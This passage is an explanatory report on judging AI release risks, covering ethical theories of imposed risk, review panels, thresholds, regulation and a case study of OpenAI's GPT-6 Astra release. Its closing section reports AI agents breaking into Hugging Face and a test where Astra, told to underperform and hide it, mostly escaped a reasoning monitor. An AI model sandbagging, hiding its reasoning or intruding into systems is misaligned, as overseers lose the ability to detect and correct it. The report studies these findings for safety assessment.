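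| Group | Uses the model? | Could gain | Could lose | Agreed to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms and other customers | Yes | Faster repairs | Money, if the model damages their systems | Yes, by contract |
| Small hospitals | Mostly not | Safer software, if someone repairs it | Records and income | No |
| Patients | No | Fewer cancelled operations | Health and privacy | No |
| Volunteers who maintain free software | Rarely | Reports of real flaws | Unpaid time | No |

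An interest is anything that makes someone's life or work go better or worse. A right is a stronger claim, which others should normally respect even when they could gain more by ignoring it. A hospital has an interest in its income, and its patients have rights to life and privacy. Reviewers should distinguish the two because a gain in one hospital's income can make up for a loss in another's, but not for a patient's death.

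Consultation can correct the table. A small hospital might explain that it can't install repairs at weekends, so a Friday release would leave it exposed for three days. But a hospital can be heard without having any influence. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) includes among its criteria for AI in the public interest that the people affected can shape a project's design and governance. The developer can't interview every hospital, but it can approach their associations and publish what it changed in response. Consultation still isn't consent, since a hospital that objects usually has no veto.

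The last step is to turn the judgement into commitments. For example, the developer might have to pay for repairs at small hospitals before the release. If one reviewer still opposes the release, the record should include her reasons and what evidence would prove her right, so that others can check later.

### The same loss for different people

The fifth step is the hardest. The $46 million expected loss could fall on 4,600 small firms that don't use the model and were not asked to accept the risk, at $10,000 each. Or it could fall on 20 large customers that accepted the risk by contract, at $2.3 million each. Although the total is the same and each customer's expected loss is 230 times each firm's, there are good reasons to object more to the first arrangement. Philosophers disagree about what those reasons are.

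Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), proposed adding up the good and bad effects of an act for each person, allowing for how certain they are, and then adding the results for everyone:

net value = Σᵢ (expected benefit to person i − expected harm to person i)

This approach includes everyone affected and counts the harm of doing nothing. If reviewers add up only dollars, the two arrangements are equally harmful. But the $10,000 loss is an average. If each small firm has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million, about 46 of them will lose that much in a typical year, and some will close. A large customer could probably absorb its loss. If reviewers therefore count a dollar lost by a small firm as three times as bad as a dollar lost by a large one, the harm is equivalent to $138 million in the first arrangement and remains $46 million in the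 second.

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses across people treats them as if they were one person. Someone who endures a painful operation gets the benefit later, but the small firms would suffer so that others could gain. If the release brought the developer's customers $60 million, the net gain would be $14 million even if the firms received nothing. The customers could then afford to compensate the firms, but the total is the same whether or not they do.

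A practical test is to ask the developer to buy insurance for the 4,600 firms. The premiums would total at least $46 million. If the people who gain from the release can't pay that much out of their gains, the release fails Bentham's test as well. If they can pay but refuse, the firms have a clear complaint.

### A right not to be put at risk

Another view starts from rights. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive a car, because every driver puts others at risk.

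In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden, he argued, when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive.

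The 4,600 firms have a strong complaint under this test, since they take on a risk and get nothing in return. If the developer offered them free scans that saved each firm an expected $12,000 a year, most would be better off with the release than without it. A firm whose software the scanner couldn't read would still have a complaint, because savings at other firms don't help it. The arrangement would also have to be fair, which is doubtful if each firm gains $2,000 and the developer gains hundreds of millions.

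People can disagree about what counts as the system in Hansson's test. The developer could say that small firms benefit from technical progress in general, but almost any risk would pass on that reasoning. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for a specific benefit that reaches the people who bear the risk.

On this view the customers' contracts matter a great deal, but a customer can consent only for itself. A hospital chain among the 20 customers can accept a financial loss, but it can't accept an injury on behalf of its patients. Consent also has to be informed, and a customer that signed without seeing the developer's test results is like the man reaching into the mailbox without knowing about the snake.

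### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Reviewers who follow it compare people's complaints one by one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once however many people are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment is as serious as the technician's pain.

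How to apply this to risk is less clear, because a firm's complaint differs before and after the event. Each small firm first faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million, but afterwards some firms have lost the full amount. With 4,600 firms and independent attacks, at least one such loss is practically certain.

Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defended judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. This view explains why a mass vaccination programme can be right even though it will almost certainly harm a few people. But it also means a developer could make complaints disappear by spreading the harm thinly. If the same $46 million fell on 4.6 million firms, each would face an expected loss of $10, and none would have a strong complaint.

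Scanlon himself argued in 1998 that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the complaint of the person who suffers it, but does affect how much care others must take to avoid it. This view takes victims more seriously, but without the allowance for care it would rule out most large projects, since building a bridge or a railway is also likely to injure somebody. For the invented developer, the practical question is whether it has taken every reasonable precaution to protect the firms that will eventually be hit.

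### Precaution

The arguments so far assume that the developer knows the probabilities. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, holds that when serious or irreversible damage is possible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

Critics such as Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), reply that a strong version of this principle forbids everything, because every option carries risks. In the invented case, it would forbid Option B because criminals might misuse the model, and Option A because flaws would stay unrepaired. Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this problem in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by proposing that people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they have little reason to trust the probabilities, care little about gains beyond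 what that option secures, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options.

The $46 million loss is bad, but it doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because the developer has a rough estimate of it and most victims could recover. Publishing the model's weights might come closer to meeting them, because nobody could reverse the decision and the worst outcome is hard to bound.

### Ten deaths or a small chance of ten thousand

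The approaches separate more sharply when lives are at stake. Suppose one option will almost certainly kill ten people, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases:

10 × 1 = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

Expected deaths alone give no reason to prefer either option. Comparing individual prospects might, depending on who the ten are. If they are ten particular patients, each faces almost certain death, while each of the 10,000 faces a one-in-a-thousand risk. The ten have by far the stronger complaint, so the gamble looks better. But if chance will pick the ten from the same 10,000 people, everyone's risk is one in a thousand under both options, and this reason for choosing the gamble disappears.

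The cautious choice is the option that kills ten people, terrible as that is. The developer could probably check whether an option will kill ten people, but a probability of one in a thousand is very hard to verify. If the true figure is one in a hundred, the expected number of deaths from the gamble is 100. A disaster that kills 10,000 people at once would also overwhelm hospitals and leave survivors without the people they depend on, so the count of deaths understates the harm.

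But the gamble has a 99.9 per cent chance of killing nobody. A decision-maker who chooses ten near-certain deaths instead has to explain to ten families why their relatives were sacrificed to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened. Reviewers are unlikely to settle this by argument alone, but they can see the choice only if the report follows Kaplan and Garrick in giving probability and damage separately.

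### Four instruments compared

Public bodies and universities have turned parts of this procedure into standard forms. The table compares four.

| Instrument | Who must use it | What it asks | After a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | Nobody; it is mainly for public bodies that buy AI | Whether AI is the right tool, whom it affects, and whether it follows UNESCO's principles | The buyer decides whether to change or abandon the project |
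| HUDERIA | Nobody; public and private bodies may adopt it | How the system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The assessor draws up a plan to reduce the risks |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Certain organisations that use high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 | Who is at risk, what harm they could suffer, and how people will oversee the system and handle complaints | The organisation reports the results to an authority but doesn't need approval |
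| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes | Risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and how the design reduces them | The funder withholds the money while the panel and the researchers discuss changes |

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its assessment in 2023 to help governments apply the recommendation on AI ethics that its members adopted in 2021. One of its early questions is whether a simpler tool would do the job, which is useful because most assessments begin after someone has already decided to use AI.

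HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. It combines a general methodology with adaptable materials for analysing the context in which an organisation uses a system. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* also provides for a plan to minimise or remove the risks the assessment finds. ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA* quotes the guidance's statement that it is not mandatory and has no legal effect. Countries can adapt it as they like, but ICTlogy points out that those bound by the Council's AI convention must still meet that convention's requirements on managing risk.

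Article 27 is the only one of the four that is legally binding. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems, except systems for critical infrastructure. It also applies to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. All of these organisations must carry out the assessment before they first use the system. The obligation was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed it to 2 December 2027.

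None of these instruments would bind the invented developer. Article 27 covers organisations that use a system, not the company that trained it, and a tool for finding software flaws would probably not count as high-risk. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which require them to assess and reduce large-scale risks but not to carry out the review of distribution and consent described here.

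### What happened at Stanford

The Stanford review has the best published evidence. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that ordinary ethics boards at American universities protect research participants but do not consider wider effects on society. Stanford's new panel covers those effects. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant application, and at least two academics from different fields read it. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, though the funder makes the final decision.

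At first, many researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel therefore added a second part to the statement, in which researchers must give principles for reducing each risk and show how their design applies them. One team that planned to measure stress at work initially promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of discussion, it committed to explaining its privacy protections in every paper, so that companies copying the technology would see them.

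In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for changes or further explanation from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported them all. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. They suggested specific ways to reduce risks on only six.

In a survey of the small projects, 58 per cent of the researchers who replied felt the review had influenced their design (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 77 per cent, according to Stanford University). The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Four of the 16 interviewees could name something they had changed, and another six expected the review to influence later work. There was no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of a review. The results are good evidence that researchers will accept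 this kind of process, but they don't establish that it prevents harm.

One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. That decision is the hardest part of the procedure, and a list of risks doesn't replace it.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. The most common risks were bias (80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). In one case, researchers realised that a program for predicting whether chemicals are toxic could also help someone find poisons. They consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The panel then began developing a framework for addressing misuse in biomedicine.

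### What developers report about social effects

Commercial developers face no such panel, so their public reports are the main evidence of what they assess. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Each report was scored in seven categories, with 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results but little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

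| Category | Average score in companies' release reports | Share of all 186 reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.97 | 50% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.76 | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.70 | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 0.59 | 59% |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 54% |
| Privacy | 0.30 | 83% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.13 | 92% |

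Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 overall, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method. A developer that reported nothing on a category scored 0, whereas an outsider that studied nothing didn't enter the data. Reuel and colleagues also restricted their main search for outside papers to peer-reviewed work, which has to describe its methods, although they included leaderboards too. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it doesn't measure how much more outsiders care.

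Reporting on environmental costs has declined. The quarterly average fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, although the first figure covers only four models. The average for bias changed less steadily. It fell from 1.50 to 1.00 over the first year and to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Comparisons within companies also suggest a decline. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias results for several early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one.

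Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought companies left out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the answers fit the table, where the best-covered category is also the one most likely to embarrass a company's customers.

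Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, for example by testing a model for bias without the developer's help. But they can't find out how much the developer paid its data labellers, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations in that category.

The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was good. The seven categories concern the model and how its developer built it, so a developer could score 3 in all of them without mentioning the 4,600 small firms.

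### Choosing a metric for a value

A detailed report is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the invented developer wants Option A to be fair to small hospitals, and its vetting team approves 90 per cent of applicants of either size. But 80 of the 100 large hospitals applied and only 50 of the 1,000 small ones did, because most small hospitals had no staff to fill in the forms. The model therefore protects 72 per cent of large hospitals and 4.5 per cent of small ones. Option A looks fair by approval rate but not by the share of hospitals protected. Both metrics are accurate, so the developer has to decide which one reflects what it means by fairness.

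Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, propose justifying such a choice in two steps. The assessor first decides what the value means in that setting by asking what people need the concept for. In a court, fairness might mean that the same rules apply to everyone, while in health care it might mean equal access to treatment. The assessor then looks for a measure that matches that meaning. For the hospitals, equal access seems the better reading, so the developer should track the share of all hospitals that it protects.

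Reporting every available metric doesn't avoid the decision, because metrics can conflict. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, but its approval rates would be 80 and 40 per cent. To approve 60 per cent of each group, it would have to refuse 20 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 20 in the second who would default. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which equal approval rates left some disadvantaged borrowers worse off, because defaulting harmed them more than not getting a loan.

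Researchers have given much more attention to some values than to others. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and found that about 90 per cent concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The other 10 per cent or so covered seven values, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability. Most measures tested only the model or its output, and a quarter covered how people interact with that output. The database searches ended in August 2023, so newer work may have changed the balance.

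*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to measure effects on people more directly. It has 809 metrics covering areas such as learning, health and relationships. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation with the system under test, and another model judges the result. Ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. In 83.3 per cent of the cases that experts checked, most of them agreed with the automated judge. If guessing would produce agreement half the time, that is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

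The benchmark can show that a model encourages dependence, but simulated users can't become dependent, so it measures behaviour that may cause harm rather than the harm itself. It also covers only people who talk to the model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which nearly all had some weakness in how they connected their scores to what they claimed to measure, and more than a fifth didn't define what they claimed to measure.

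### Criticisms of ethical review

Critics often say that reviews turn into box-ticking. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) makes this complaint about medical research, where some scientists treat approval as a hurdle to clear before the real work starts, and recommends reviewing projects again afterwards. Many of the Stanford researchers, however, wanted a more detailed form with examples, although one worried that it would become a template. A conversation between the panel and the researchers can partly prevent box-ticking. When panellists asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, the team explained why living near an ice sheet didn't make the findings more relevant to those communities, and the panel accepted the answer. On a form, the team would have had to write something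 about sharing the findings anyway. The invented developer could also hold a second review six months after release and compare small hospitals' expected losses with their actual ones.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Stanford panellists, who rate their concern about a proposal from 1 to 5, differed over how readily to recommend rejection and whether poor research methods are an ethical problem. Bernstein and colleagues don't report how often two panellists gave the same proposal similar ratings, so the outcome may depend partly on who reviews it. Disagreement is less of a weakness if the panel finds out its cause. Two reviewers who rate the hospital risk 1 and 5 may have different beliefs about how many hospitals have working backups, which someone can check. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree about whether a free scan makes up for the risk. The panel should note the cause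 in its record of dissent.

A more serious problem is that developers usually review themselves. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that even grant applicants have little reason to volunteer bad news when the forms ask mainly about benefits. A company that expects to earn millions from a launch has even less reason to do so. The European Union's research programme dealt with this by adding an outside review. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in their own checklist, and independent experts then screened proposals that might raise ethical issues.

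Companies reply that outsiders lack the information to judge. The missing data on labour conditions shows that they are partly right, but this is a reason to give outsiders access. Züger and colleagues designed an audit in which external researchers interview a project's staff about its goals, data and effects once the system is in use, then publish a rating for public debate. The audit still depends on the project's cooperation, and because it happens after release, it comes too late for an irreversible decision. The Stanford panel had influence because researchers couldn't get their funding without going through it. The invented developer could give an outside panel similar influence by letting it delay the launch.

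Reviews of this kind tend to pay little attention to rare catastrophes. When Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the first year's small projects into 14 themes, the most frequent were unrepresentative data and harm to particular groups, and none was specifically about catastrophe. That is reasonable for most university projects, but it also reflects the method. Reviewers can easily picture a patient harmed by a biased program and consult people like her, but they cannot consult the victims of a disaster that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

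A panel reviewing a single case can easily dismiss a small risk, but small risks add up across developers. If 1,000 developers each took an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. Other methods can estimate such risks, but an estimate doesn't decide whether a company may impose them on people who have no say. The panel should therefore consider the worst credible outcome separately, even if it looks unlikely, and ask what would happen if every developer in the same position made the same choice.

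## Comparing the methods and reaching a decision

Each of the four methods answers a question that the others can't, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| | Scenario planning | Capability analysis | Quantitative risk modelling | Ethical evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the decision hold up if the world develops differently? | What can the system do when someone makes it try? | How likely is each harm, and how large? | Who gains, who loses, and is the risk acceptable? |
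| **Evidence needed** | Trends, and expert views on the main uncertainties | The model, sound tests and skilled testers | Harm pathways, baseline data, test results and expert estimates | A list of the people affected, and their own views |
| **Form of the result** | Options compared across several futures | Success rates on tasks | A range for the expected harm | A reasoned judgement with conditions and dissent |
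| **Typical error** | Leaving out the future in which the plan fails | Mistaking weak testing for a weak model | Precise figures that rest on one wrong assumption | Overlooking people who never use the system |
| **Cost** | Low for a workshop, moderate for full narratives | Low for question sets, very high for simulated networks | High, mostly in experts' time | Low for a form, moderate with real consultation |
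| **Out of date** | In about a year | Within months, or at the next upgrade | When any important input changes | When different people bear the risk |

### Which method to rely on

When good records exist, quantitative modelling should carry the most weight. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describes cybersecurity as well suited to it. Analysts know roughly how much crime there was in the past, organisations already report many attacks, and attackers will probably exploit weak systems before strong ones, so small harms should give warning of large ones. The last reason is less convincing now that models can take over a hardened simulated network.

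When numerical risk estimates would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues would sort risks by how far a harm pathway has progressed, and use capabilities alone only as a last resort. Most developers work in the opposite order, starting with capabilities, because capability tests are easier to run. These tests may also be the only evidence a developer can trust if it has to decide within a month.

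Past attack rates are much less useful for predicting attacks when the attacker adapts. A criminal can change targets in a day, but is still limited to what his skill and tools allow. Capability analysis is therefore the better guide to this kind of risk, especially if testers attack the model's safeguards as a criminal would. Any estimate of likelihood should then depend on which defences are in place.

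If nobody can list all the possible outcomes, assigning a probability to each listed harm gives false reassurance. Scenario planning is more helpful because developers can use it to choose an option that works tolerably well in very different futures and that they can still reverse.

Some disputes are about values and would continue even if both sides agreed on the figures. If an adviser to the invented developer opposes Option C because he thinks it is wrong to put patients at risk for the sake of paying customers, no test will change his mind. Addressing his objection requires an ethical evaluation, and perhaps a different way of sharing the benefits.

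### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer also needs a rule that turns results into action, preferably one that it wrote down before it saw them. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. For instance, the invented developer could restrict any model that takes over its simulated hospital network in more than 10 per cent of runs. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule that no release may add more than $25 million a year to expected losses. (These figures, like all those for the hospital case, are invented.)

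*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Testers can check a capability threshold fairly reliably, but it doesn't measure harm, since the same score may be dangerous now but harmless later, when defences are better. Developers have also tended to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster without asking how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict. Without a common unit of risk, they may tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another.

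Risk thresholds limit what people care about, the risk of harm, and use the same unit for every danger. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce an estimate just below it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. In the hospital case, the developer could do this in three steps:

1. It sets the risk threshold at $25 million a year in added losses.
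2. It uses its risk model to find where that limit lies. With 120 criminal groups, three attempts each and $1.2 million of damage per success, the yearly loss is $432 million × p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The baseline loss is $16 million, so the total may not exceed $41 million, and p has to stay below about 9.5 per cent.
3. It asks experts which test result corresponds to that value. Suppose they expect attackers to reach 9.5 per cent with a model that takes over the simulated network in a fifth of runs. The developer sets the capability threshold at a tenth, to leave a margin.

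Once a developer has used a risk model to set a capability threshold, testers can apply the threshold without estimating any harm. The developer makes the uncertain estimate before it knows how its next model will score, so it has less opportunity to adjust the estimate to justify a launch. However, any error in the risk model carries over to the threshold, and the threshold becomes outdated when attackers or defences change.

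Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They would even let a company keep a threshold that seems too lax by its own estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or the estimates look unreliable. This exception is reasonable given how rough the estimates are, but it also gives companies a convenient excuse for lax thresholds, and outsiders can judge its use only if the company publishes its reasons.

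A developer can also use two limits. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If the developer set a lower limit of $2 million, a release that added $18 million would fall between its two limits, and the developer would still have to add every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

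### Borrowing a limit from aviation

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an obvious candidate for a limit on AI risk. European guidance on certifying aircraft derives the figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a target of one serious accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the target equally among them.

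AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's, and nobody can count the ways it can fail. Measuring risk per hour of use is also a problem. If 100 million people each used a model for an hour a day, they would use it for 36.5 billion hours a year, and a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow about 36 a year. The damage from an air crash is also limited, whereas a single attack on shared software could affect thousands of organisations.

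Proving that a model met the limit would be just as difficult. The developer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe, under the rule of dividing three by the number of trials. A model with 100 million users would accumulate those hours in a month, but only by exposing the public to the risk first. And a month without a catastrophe would be little evidence about the next one if attackers learned something new.

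Other industries don't offer a single standard to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable frequency ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new number is more than three times as high, but the overall strictness barely changed because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

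The way other industries divide responsibility between regulators and companies may be more worth borrowing than their numerical risk thresholds. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard, whereas AI developers mostly do both themselves.

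### Weighing benefits against risks

A limit based only on harm would be the same for a cure for a disease and a new video filter, even though their benefits differ greatly. Caputo and colleagues think that large benefits may sometimes justify extra risk, but that nobody can yet measure the benefits of AI well enough to compare them reliably with the risks.

Shipping regulators have worked out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, measuring benefit by airlines' revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. Using revenue would also let a company impose more risk just because it charged higher prices.

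It helps to compare options by the difference between one and the next. Suppose Option A would save defenders $10 million a year through better repairs but add $4 million in losses from attacks, mainly because criminals steal some vetted users' accounts. Suppose also that Option B would save $30 million and add $46.2 million in losses, while Option C would save $28 million and, if its restrictions keep attackers' chance of success at the baseline, add $18.6 million in losses.

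Option B saves defenders only $2 million more than Option C and adds $27.6 million more in losses, so B is better than C only if there are about seven criminal groups or fewer. Compared with no release, B looks like a close decision because it breaks even at about 65 groups. A developer that made only the second comparison would spend its time investigating whether there are more than about 65 groups, when the choice between B and C depends on whether there are more than about seven.

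Even a favourable balance leaves open whether the people who bear the losses get anything in return.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues accept computing power as a first filter, but consider it too indirect a measure of harm to use for deciding whether a release is safe.

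The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that choose another way still have to meet the Act's requirements. For each systemic risk, a signatory models how the harm could come about, estimates its probability and severity, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number, a band or a word such as "moderate". To judge acceptability, the signatory sorts risks into measurable tiers, which it defines by the model's capabilities and, if it chooses, by risk estimates as well. It also has to allow a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk enough.

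The Code therefore makes capability thresholds the usual basis for decisions and leaves numerical risk thresholds optional. That is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that a signatory doesn't have to derive its capability tiers from a stated limit on harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

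These figures define which risks the law covers but set no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own thresholds, and publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new frontier model.

Most of the harm in the hospital case would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The $46.2 million in added losses comes from many separate break-ins, none of them near the $1 billion threshold. The imagined $5 billion attack on the hospitals' scheduling company might be large enough, but it wouldn't count as an attack without meaningful human oversight if a criminal closely directed the model throughout. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without ever assessing the harm that hospitals are most likely to suffer.

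### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a leading developer applies a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both developments as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards during training.

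OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to how many people would suffer or how likely an attack is.

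In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inflated because the model remembered some of the flaws from training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. On a version rebuilt with newer flaws, it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

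OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protections in a copy of the browser that lacked some of the public version's defences, and another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside tester, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

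Irregular's result is hard to square with a threshold about well-protected systems, and two products seem too few to count as "many". OpenAI's rating still seems right, because the model's successes were real, while its failures in Irregular's tests might reflect the limits of those tests. Rating the model too high would cause some delay and inconvenience, but rating it too low could give attackers a dangerous tool.

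OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with restrictions much like those of Option C. The standard version blocks advanced cyber work. A small group of testers was the first allowed to use Astra for such work, and vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92 per cent for the version for vetted defenders. Other systems monitor for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the restrictions could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

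OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra contains no quantitative risk modelling. OpenAI considered three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. It asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money each would take. But the system card's section on these risks gives no probability for any of them and no limit on the risk OpenAI would accept. It also measures how useful Astra is to defenders without comparing that benefit with the harm to others. OpenAI's unpublished internal Safeguards Report may go further. Outsiders can therefore debate whether Astra crossed the capability threshold, but have little basis for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, chief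 executive Sam Altman said White House officials reviewed the model and asked for no changes to its safeguards. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't show how large the officials thought the risk was.

An estimate would have been especially useful for one safeguard, monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told each model to answer questions badly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would deceive anyone unprompted. Monitors that also had access to its actions did much better in some other tests. But a risk model would have required a figure for how much protection the monitoring provides, which readers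 could then have disputed.

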